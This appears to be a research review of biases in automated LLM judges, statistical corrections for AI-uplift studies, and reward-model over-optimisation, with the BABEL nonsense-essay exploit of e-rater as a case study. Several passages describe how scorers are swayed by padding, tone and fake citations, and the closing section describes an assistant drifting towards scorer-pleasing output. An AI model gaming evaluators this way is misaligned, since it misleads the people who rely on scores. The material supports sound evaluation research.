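A preference for long answers was one of the first biases researchers found in automated scorers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test in which researchers lengthened answers containing lists by adding reworded copies of the list items. The copies added no new information, but the judges often preferred the longer answers. GPT-4 showed this bias far less often than the other models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also reported that its judges favoured longer arguments, even when those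 arguments were weaker and less persuasive.

However, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much longer one answer was than the other and which one the judge preferred. The correlation was about 0.01 or less for each of the 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one set of instructions and one way of measuring the bias. A judge could also react strongly to length and still have a correlation close to zero, if it rewarded longer answers that were more complete and punished those that were merely padded.

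*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers with altered versions of themselves. When the extra length was only filler, three of five judges preferred the longer version, a Claude model leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter version had lost real content, all five usually preferred the complete one. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, so one judge's result is a poor guide to another's.

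The newest judges seem to have moved from rewarding padding to punishing it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer, and the researchers then altered one answer or added a remark about it. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. When the better answer was padded, all five 2026 models turned against it often enough to count as biased, although they were instructed to ignore length.

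Some of that reaction may be reasonable. In this part of the test, both answers were correct and complete. One was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding could remove that advantage. An expert marking only the reasoning would ignore the padding, but the judges had instructions to consider several qualities of an answer.

### Authority and tone

A scorer's verdict may also depend on who appears to have produced an argument. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and swapped them to see whether the verdict changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred answers labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. An "expert" label had the strongest effect on GPT-4o. On creative writing, swapping labels changed up to 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts and up to 22% of Gemini's. The judges' explanations did not mention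 the labels and instead credited the winning answers with clarity, fluency or completeness. Anyone who uses a scorer to compare people's work with AI-assisted work should therefore remove every sign of who produced each answer.

Citations can instead count against an answer. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to some answers, judges tended to choose those answers less often. They measured this most fully on typed decision models, which are cheap scorers that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The typical model chose the better answer 66% of the time with no citation, 41% when the better answer had a fake citation and 81% when the worse one did. The language models from 2026 also chose the better answer less often when it had a fake citation. Some of the references were implausible, so penalising them may have been sensible. Only a test with real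 references could show whether the judges would penalise good sources too.

Tone had the largest effect. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the newer language models were affected to a similar extent. The better answer was better only in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can spoil, so the result does not show that tone would outweigh a serious error in reasoning. The typical decision model did react to fallacies, lowering its probability for the better answer by 0.83 when the researchers broke that answer's reasoning instead.

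The five models from 2026 avoid some weaknesses of older models. None was biased by a claim that most people preferred one answer, or by the name of a famous model. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the newer models reacted more strongly to some other cues, particularly padding, and across all the tests they still reacted wrongly to between 9 and 11 prompts in 100 on average, compared with about 9 for GPT-4o.

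### Self-preference

A person who drafts a report with a language model may have the same model score it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier experiments which found that leading models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. Such a preference would not be an error if the model's own answers were better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with known answers to test whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were more often right. The harmful kind of self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge could not solve well. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this harmful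 self-preference.

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answers, it may not be favoring itself, since a judge that cannot solve a problem is likely to accept any model's mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing this preference with the judge's preference for equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Suppose that a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one on 40% of hard questions, and prefers the other model's wrong answer on 35% of them. Only the 5-point difference is self-preference, and the rest is due to the difficulty of the questions.

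These methods need correct answers, which open-ended arguments lack. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks and tries to reduce self-preference by adjusting response style and the data used in later stages of training. This approach suggests that familiar style is part of the cause. Its findings fit those of Goel and colleagues, whose judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A scorer from a different developer is therefore a reasonable but incomplete precaution, because models from different developers increasingly resemble each other.

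### Are scorers more easily swayed than people?

Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues tested human graders. Lukassen and colleagues point out that some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none. Either the questions where almost every verdict changed are hard for any model, or the rewrites damaged more than the tone. Only human judgements of the same answers could show which explanation is right.

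Two older studies compared language models with people as judges, and their results differ on whether people are better. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, in which language models preferred longer answers more than people did. They also cite a 2024 study led by Guiming Hardy Chen, in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), that study also tested whether judges overlooked misinformation. Length bias has since changed so much that the 2023 result may no longer hold, and neither study shows how current scorers compare with people.

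*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compared how people and GPT-4 Turbo judged which side was right in the same debate transcripts. The model was overconfident, while the people were underconfident. A user who relied on the model's most confident verdicts would have trusted it too much. However, the experiment did not vary the debaters' style while holding their arguments fixed, so it does not show whether style caused the overconfidence.

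In *RealMath-Eval*, the second human grader's marks were far closer to the original marks than any model's were. This is good evidence that trained markers with a detailed rubric mark students' maths better than the models of early 2026. It is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the students were not trying to impress anyone and rewriting their work changed little.

The claim that persuasive presentation sways automated scorers more easily than expert judges is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by giving experts and current scorers the same arguments in plain and persuasive versions, with the reasoning held constant. The result may depend on which people take part. The debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed how readily members of the public change their views, but none of the participants marked an argument.

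## Comparing assisted with unassisted work, and correcting scores with a human sample

A scorer that is no easier to sway than an expert can still distort a measure of uplift if its scores depend on a feature of presentation that AI assistance changes.

### How presentation becomes false uplift

Suppose that a scorer's mark is the quality of the reasoning, plus an amount that depends on presentation, plus random error. Over many texts the random error averages out, which leaves:

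measured uplift = true change in quality + *k* × change in presentation

Here *k* is how strongly the scorer reacts to presentation. If each extra point of polish adds 0.2 to the score, and assistance adds 1.5 points of polish, measured uplift will be 0.3 too high. If *k* is negative, as it seems to be for recent judges that score padded answers lower, the same effect can hide a real improvement.

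Randomly assigning people to the two groups does not solve this. It makes the groups similar in ability and effort before the work starts, but the assistance then changes how the work is presented. Adjusting for a feature such as length is also risky, because an assistant may lengthen a report by supplying evidence the writer had missed, and the adjustment would then remove part of the real benefit.

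An example with pass-or-fail verdicts shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that half the work in each group is sound and that the scorer passes 90% of sound work in both. It also passes 29% of the unsound assisted work but only 10% of the unsound unassisted work. The last two figures are the shares of worthless critiques by models and by people to which the untrained Qwen judge in the last section gave top marks, and the rest are invented. The pass rates are then:

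- assisted: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 59.5%
- unassisted: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%

The study would report a gain of 9.5 percentage points when assistance had improved nothing.

A scorer that usually agrees with experts can still show a false gain from assistance. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge who agrees with the true verdicts at a rate *r* can misstate a pass rate by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Suppose that half the work in each group is sound and the scorer is right 90% of the time in both. If all its mistakes on assisted work are undeserved passes and all its mistakes on unassisted work are undeserved fails, the pass rates will be 60% for assisted work and 40% for unassisted work, a false gain of 20 points.

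### Correcting pass rates group by group

If researchers know how often a scorer makes each kind of mistake, they can use its pass rate to work out what share of the work is sound. The calculation requires the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of sound work it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of unsound work it fails.

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

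Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Researchers estimate the two figures from a human audit sample.

In the example, the scorer's specificity is 0.71 for assisted work and 0.90 for unassisted work. Correcting each group with its own figure gives the right answer for both:

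- assisted: (0.595 + 0.71 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.305 / 0.61 = 50%
- unassisted: (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%

Pooling the audit samples to save effort and using one specificity for everyone, here the average of 0.805, makes the result worse than no correction at all.

| | Assisted | Unassisted | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of sound work | 50% | 50% | none |
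| Share the scorer passes | 59.5% | 50% | 9.5 points |
| Corrected with separate specificities | 50% | 50% | none |
| Corrected with one pooled specificity | 56.7% | 43.3% | about 13.5 points |

The false gain grows because the correction divides it by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes sound and unsound work equally often. When a scorer makes the same mistakes in both groups, its errors shrink a real difference to *J* times its true size. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, *J* is 0.6 and a real gain of 10 points appears as 6. Dividing by *J* reverses this. But when sensitivity and specificity are pooled across the groups, the false gap is also divided by *J*, as if it were a real gap that had shrunk, and 9.5 points becomes 9.5 / 0.705, or about 13.5.

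The correction also adds uncertainty, because a limited audit gives only rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. They used a tenth of the votes to measure how often one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, made mistakes, and estimated six models' win rates on the rest. The correction greatly reduced the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

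Experts could also skip the scorer and report how much of the sample they judged to be sound. Lee and colleagues worked out when corrected scores are more precise than this estimate. If half the work is sound and the scorer is equally accurate on sound and unsound work, it has to be right about 85% of the time. The required accuracy is higher when most of the work is sound or most of it is unsound. None of the seven automated judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

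### Prediction-powered inference

Another method subtracts the scorer's average error without separating the two kinds of mistake, so it works for marks on any scale. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions but few careful measurements. For averages, it is closely related to a long-standing method in survey statistics.

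Suppose that a program scores everything and experts also judge a random sample of *n* pieces, which leaves *N* pieces with only an automated score. The estimate is:

corrected average = average automated score on the *N* pieces − average of (automated score − expert score) on the *n* pieces

The 95% interval around it is:

± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the automated scores / *N*)

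When *N* is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term. That term depends on how much the scorer's errors vary, not on their average. If a scorer always scores one point too high, this does no harm, because subtracting the average error removes the extra point.

In an uplift study, researchers correct each group's average separately and then subtract. For example, each group might have 100 reports judged by experts and 2,000 scored only by the program, on a five-point scale. The program gives the assisted reports an average of 3.9 and the unassisted ones 3.5, an apparent uplift of 0.4. In the audit samples, its scores exceed the experts' by an average of 0.4 on assisted reports and 0.1 on unassisted ones. The corrected averages are 3.5 and 3.4, so the uplift is only 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.6 for the errors and 0.8 for the automated scores, the margin of error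 on that uplift is 0.17 in either direction, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the predictions are, but their basic method requires the audit sample and the remaining work to come from the same population. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the interval wider than one that uses the expert labels alone. To address this, it multiplies the automated part of the calculation by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves only the experts' average.

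The pass-or-fail example allows a direct comparison of these methods. Suppose that experts judge 200 random pieces from each group and that the scorer judges so many more that only the audit limits precision. The formulas give these approximate 95% margins for the difference between the groups:

| Method | Margin on the uplift |
|---|---|
| Expert judgements alone | ± 9.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity, estimated for each group | ± 10.2 points |
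| Prediction-powered inference | ± 7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ± 6.8 points |

The first correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the scorer, because it uses the experts' verdicts only to measure the scorer's mistakes, not to estimate directly how much of the work is sound.

Discarding that information has an advantage, however. Suppose that a scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 judges work that is 50% sound, but its audit sample came from an earlier batch that was only 25% sound. The scorer passes 30% of the earlier batch, so its pass rate seems 5 points too high. It passes 50% of the new work, which is correct, but prediction-powered inference would subtract those 5 points and give 45%. The correction with sensitivity and specificity still gives 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since people often build an audit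 set once and reuse it. But it stays accurate only if the scorer's chance of a mistake depends on nothing except whether the work is sound, which is in doubt when comparing assisted with unassisted work.

### When a correction reverses the result

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two groups share one correction. The groups were answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two other models judged whether each answer was right, and the key gave the true difference in accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge. Any brackets contain the 95% interval.

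| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but it came out well behind on the raw scores and much further behind after the shared correction. Both intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically significant. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal. Separate corrections with sensitivity and specificity removed the false confidence, but even with twice as many labelled answers, the interval was too wide to be useful.

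Weighted prediction-powered inference at least ranked the two models correctly, but it overstated the gap between them, and three of its four intervals in biology missed the true value. The judge was weak in this subject, with a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When the judge is this weak, the method relies mainly on the labelled sample, and an unlucky sample would push all of these estimates in the same direction.

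Fiedler recommends calculating *J* for each group, and the difference between the groups, before trusting any correction. In biology, the difference was large enough to be a clear warning. In maths, it was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. A difference compatible with zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

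A small audit will often miss a real difference between the groups. In the pass-or-fail example, *J* is 0.61 for assisted work and 0.80 for unassisted work, a gap of 0.19. With 200 audited pieces per group, the 95% margin on that gap is about 0.14, so the audit would usually detect it. With 50 per group, the margin is about 0.27, so the researchers would usually find no significant difference and might conclude that they can pool their samples.

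Fiedler also advises researchers to say whether their figures are raw or corrected, which correction they used, how many labelled examples it rested on and whether the groups shared those examples. They should report the scorer's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals, and state which sources of chance variation the intervals cover. If the warning signs are bad, they should weaken the claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable estimate. His results concern right-or-wrong verdicts on short answers, but he argues that the main lessons also apply to graded marks.

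### Separating the grader from the work

The methods so far estimate a corrected average. Researchers may also want to know why human and automated marks differ, since a lenient scorer and an erratic one need different remedies. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a statistical framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fit one regression to all the marks, human and automated, and split each mark into parts:

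mark = baseline + grader + source of the work + (grader × source) + item + (grader × item)

The grader term measures how lenient each grader is in general. The source term measures whether one model's answers score higher than another's across all graders. The combined grader and source term shows whether a particular grader favours a particular model. The last two terms show whether some questions get higher marks and whether graders disagree about some questions more than others.

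Dubois and colleagues compare language models, but a researcher could use "assisted" and "unassisted" as the two sources. The interaction between grader and source would then measure the differential error. In the earlier five-point example, the program scored assisted reports 0.4 points higher than the experts did and unassisted reports 0.1 points higher, so the interaction would be 0.3 points. Leaving it out of the regression, like applying one correction to both groups, would treat the program's error as the same for both, and some of the 0.3 points would be counted as uplift.

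The regression assumes that marks from 1 to 10 reflect a continuous underlying scale, and it estimates where on that scale each mark begins. Moving from 9 to 10 can therefore require a larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. The regression is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term. When several experts and several programs have marked the work, it can estimate an average for each type of grader while allowing individuals to differ. Even an expert who marked only a few pieces then contributes useful information.

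One of the examples shows why this is more informative than a single agreement figure. Krippendorff's alpha between human and automated graders was below zero, which on its own suggests severe disagreement. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's general leniency, so most of the disagreement was about how generous to be.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns its developers put in the data, but not how often real scorers show those patterns. The framework cannot determine whether people or programs are right when they differ, so the researcher has to treat the experts as the standard, as with the other corrections. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, links to free software for fitting the regressions.

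### How many expert judgements a scorer can save

A corrected scorer saves money only if it reduces the number of pieces that experts have to judge. Dorner and colleagues worked out the largest possible saving. It depends on the correlation, ρ, between the automated and expert verdicts on the work in question. With unlimited automated scores, each expert judgement can be worth at most this many:

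1 / (1 − ρ²)

When automated scores have a correlation of 0.5 with expert judgements, combining the two makes 100 expert judgements worth 133 used alone. A correlation of 0.8 makes them worth 278. More automated scores cannot raise these figures, because experts are still needed to measure the scorer's average error.

The same expression limits the gain from prediction-powered inference with graded marks. On LMCA, the dataset of rated conceptual arguments, Claude Opus 5's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.56 with the experts', and the estimated ceiling for an ideal judge was 0.85. If those correlations held for a new batch of arguments, 100 expert ratings combined with Opus 5's would be as informative as at least 146 expert ratings alone. With an ideal judge, they would be as informative as about 360, so experts would still have to supply more than a quarter of the ratings they would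 need without a scorer.

In their main result, Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. A judge that makes as many errors as the model can't provide much information about which answers are wrong. For example, if a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and its judge makes five mistakes, the judge might reject all five wrong answers and five right ones, so that half of its rejections are false.

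The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each piece is simply right or wrong, and the judge gives a right-or-wrong verdict.
- Experts label a random sample, and the estimate has to be unbiased.
- The method uses only the verdicts, without modelling which questions are likely to cause mistakes.
- The judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

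The researchers prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking the work is much easier than producing it, or when there are enough expert labels to train a specialised scorer. Choosing the audit sample more cleverly might also help, but in their tests this rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for leading models.

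Real savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two unless one of the leading judges of 2024 evaluated the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never reached two. The studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found that a scorer added more than 50% to the value of the expert labels. Those judges are old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the work it is judging.

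In the pass-or-fail example, when half the assisted work is sound, the scorer is right about 80.5% of it. That is well above the 50% that is sound, so the limit of two does not apply, but the correlation still makes each expert judgement worth only 1.6, compared with 2.8 for unassisted work. If assistance improved until 90% of the work was sound, the same scorer would be right about 88% of it. The limit would then apply, and each expert judgement would be worth only 1.3. In an uplift study, a scorer with fixed error rates therefore saves less expert time on assisted work as the assistance gets better.

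### Uplift studies that used both kinds of scoring

In Chen and colleagues' study, automated scoring showed a benefit in student research proposals that human reviewers did not see. Three more studies from 2026 combined human and automated scoring and handled this problem in different ways.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some participants had an AI assistant. Its human graders did not know that anyone had used AI. The researchers told them to expect wide variation in quality and not to mark down answers for seeming too good. That instruction is sensible, given that the Rwandan clinicians preferred human answers.

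The measured benefit of AI was somewhat larger when Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and somewhat smaller when Gemini Flash 3.0 did. More detailed marking criteria also seemed to make it larger. But the difference in benefit between more and less educated participants, the study's main question, hardly changed. We would expect this if each scorer favours or penalises assisted work to the same degree in both education groups, because the error then cancels when the researchers subtract one group's benefit from the other's. A study can therefore reliably show who benefits more from AI even if the size of the benefit is uncertain.

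*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which both groups had AI assistance. On one task, documents from pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using AI scored about 5 points lower than documents from pairs who used it as they liked. The automated grader gave scores 4.9 points higher than people did, but it agreed with human graders slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.56 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect). The researchers tested whether this 4.9-point gap differed between the groups and found no significant difference on either task (p = 0.18 and p = 0.12). They concluded that the grading had not distorted their comparison.

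That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A non-significant result can mean that the two groups had the same error, or that the sample was too small to reveal a difference. Since the average error was as large as the effect, even a moderate difference in error between the groups would have mattered. Controlling for document length reduced the study's effect by a third, which is one reason for concern, although some of that third may be real if the longer documents contained more useful work. An interval for the difference in error would have shown how much distortion the data could rule out.

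*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, published in October 2026, took the most cautious approach. A language model graded participants' notebooks on eight items for completeness and validity, two of the researchers checked the grades, and the results use only the human-verified scores. The results therefore don't depend on the model's errors averaging out, but people still have to look at every notebook, and the suggested grades may influence them.

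*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an automated judge for teaching videos, provides evidence of that influence. Twelve experts scored videos alone, then scored them again after seeing the judge's scores and explanations. Their agreement with one another rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Their average error fell by 0.14 points, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 when measured against standards set without AI. No comparison group scored the videos twice without seeing the judge's output, so a second look may account for part of the change. Even so, experts in an audit should record their scores before they see the automated judge's, because if they move towards its scores, the audit will underestimate its errors.

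### Why checking uncertain cases is not enough

Because expert time is limited, many systems use routing, in which the program handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. For example, it might accept anything it scores at 0.9 or above, reject anything below 0.3 and send the rest to an expert. Routing improves individual decisions when the program's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well.

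It cannot catch mistakes that the program makes confidently. The untrained Qwen judge gave top marks to 29% of unsound assisted work, so if 500 of 1,000 assisted pieces were unsound, 145 of them would pass without an expert seeing them.

Routing can also bias a comparison. Dorner and colleagues warn that when judges abstain if they are unsure, the abstentions introduce a new error if they are related to how well the evaluated model performs. A similar problem could arise in an uplift study. If polish makes a scorer more confident, the scorer will send fewer assisted pieces to the experts, who will then correct fewer of its mistakes in that group. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the routed cases, which contain no information about errors in work the experts never saw.

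To estimate how often the program is wrong when it is confident, researchers need experts to judge a random sample of the confident cases. Suppose a program scores 1,000 pieces, sends 200 uncertain ones to experts and decides the other 800 itself. The experts also judge 80 of those 800, chosen at random, and find that the program misjudged 12. The best estimate is that it misjudged 15% of the 800, or 120 pieces, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 180.

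Researchers can then combine the two sets by weighting each by its share of the work. The uncertain cases count for 20% and the confident ones for 80%, even though the experts judged more of the uncertain ones. Pooling all 280 expert judgements without weights would give the uncertain cases far too much influence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach to uneven accuracy by building a judge's rates of true and false passes into the estimate. One version lets these rates vary between parts of the material.

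In an uplift study, experts need to judge separate random samples of assisted and unassisted work, each including some pieces that the scorer passed or failed with confidence. The resulting estimates apply only to the kind of work the experts judged. If participants switch to an assistant that writes differently, or the researchers replace the scorer, the old error rates may no longer hold. Researchers can test a new scorer on texts that experts have already judged, but work written with a new assistant needs new expert judgements.

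## What happens when writers and models optimise for the score

Once people use automated scores to decide what to write, submit or reinforce, the work being scored changes, and a scorer that was accurate before may stop being accurate.

### Why top-scoring work is overrated

Suppose the quality of a batch of essays has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scorer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The scores then correlate at 0.8 with quality, which is better than most results in this field. If we pick the highest-scoring of 100 such essays, on average it will score 3.1 points above the mean, of which 2.0 points are quality and 1.1 are error. This happens because picking the top score favours essays the scorer overrated as well as good ones.

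Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors like these, which are normally distributed and independent of quality:

share of a high score that is quality = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the share is 1/1.5625, or 64%. Under this rule, harder selection raises quality by less than it raises scores, but never lowers it. Quality can fall when the errors depend on the kind of work. For example, among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better because they contain more information, so a scorer learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the scorer learned from, and the extra words add nothing. Over-optimisation means pushing a score up until the quality it stood for stops rising or falls.

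### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure this effect, but human ratings would have cost too much. They used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and called its scores the "gold" standard. They trained other scorers, most of them far smaller, to imitate its choices. They then optimised language models against these imitations and tracked how the gold score changed.

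They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did, and grows as the two move apart. Its square root is *d*. When a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality follows this curve:

gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is how fast quality improves at first, and *b* is how quickly the scorer's errors reduce the improvement. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at *d* = 2. It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10, even though the optimised score keeps rising.

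*d* grows very slowly with this method. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a *d* of about 1.2, and choosing the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives about 3.2. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. With a worse scorer, for which *b* is 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. Its curve has a different form:

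gain = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gain peaks at a *d* of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The constants differ between the two methods, and a given *d* means something different for each. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, because each step of training builds on the last. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the optimised score rather than against *d*, the two methods looked much more alike.

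Larger scorers and more training data reduced over-optimisation, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation and did not over-optimise more. Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

Because the gold scorer was a model trained on human choices, the curves don't show what happens when people themselves approve of bad answers. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

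*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scorer. Correcting for length, a known bias, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which of a scorer's errors do the damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the optimised model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

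original probability × e^(score/*t*)

The more strongly training optimises for the score, the smaller *t* is. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *t* is 0.1, about 63% of the optimised model's answers come from the top tenth of scores and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. A scorer can therefore misgrade answers below the top tenth and still train a good model, provided it ranks the top tenth correctly. If it reverses the order at the top, it looks acceptable at first and then fails badly.

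A scorer can correlate well with experts across a whole range of work and still make the errors that matter most in training. The untrained Qwen judge often gave worthless critiques its highest marks, so it would have been a dangerous training signal whatever its average accuracy. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that exploitation will be a major challenge even for the trained version.

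### Nonsense essays with top marks

People were exploiting automated scorers before language models could write essays. Essay-scoring programs have traditionally added up features that a computer can count, such as the share of rare words, which stands in for good vocabulary. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, which anyone can buy.

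In 2014 Les Perelman and three students built BABEL, a program that generates grammatical but nonsensical essays from up to three keywords. They met once a week and finished it in four weeks. All four scoring engines they could test gave its essays high marks. One was e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS) and helps to mark the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a GRE practice site, where e-rater gave them between 4 and 6 points out of 6. Sixteen got the top mark, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were at least 950 words long.

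In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the test makers conceded that e-rater gives nonsense essays high scores. They generated more than 106,000 essays with BABEL, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5. A newer version was somewhat stricter but still far too generous. They then built a detector that made no mistakes in telling BABEL essays from real ones across 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or less.

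Cahill and colleagues add that nobody is likely to write such nonsense in an exam, and that people mark the essays e-rater flags. Perelman notes in *BABEL Generator* that e-rater supplies only one of the two scores on each GRE essay. When its score is far from the human one, experts mark the essay again and ETS usually discards e-rater's score.

Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because BABEL was only a demonstration. The real risk, he argues, is that students learn to inflate readable essays in ways the detector will miss. ETS researchers found that replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged, but Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The BABEL test used complete nonsense and the synonym test used very light edits, so neither showed how much a well-coached student could gain.

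Current language models would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense, and the newest judges often mark down padding. The dispute is still useful because the detector was perfect only against the trick its makers knew about. Cahill and colleagues themselves say it is common for someone to find a weakness and for developers then to repair it.

### How writers learn what a scorer likes

Writers can over-optimise a score without generating thousands of texts, because teachers and coaching companies notice what earns marks and pass it on. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be having students memorise well-written passages, which people recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater does not. Perelman offers another possible reason, that e-rater misses many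 of these students' mistakes with articles.

An AI assistant could speed up this loop. A writer asks for several versions of a report, runs them through a scorer and submits the one that scores highest. The writer then asks for more in the same style, and colleagues copy it. If the assistant's developer trains it on users' approval, it may start to produce that style unprompted. This can happen even if nobody understands the scorer or intends to deceive anyone.

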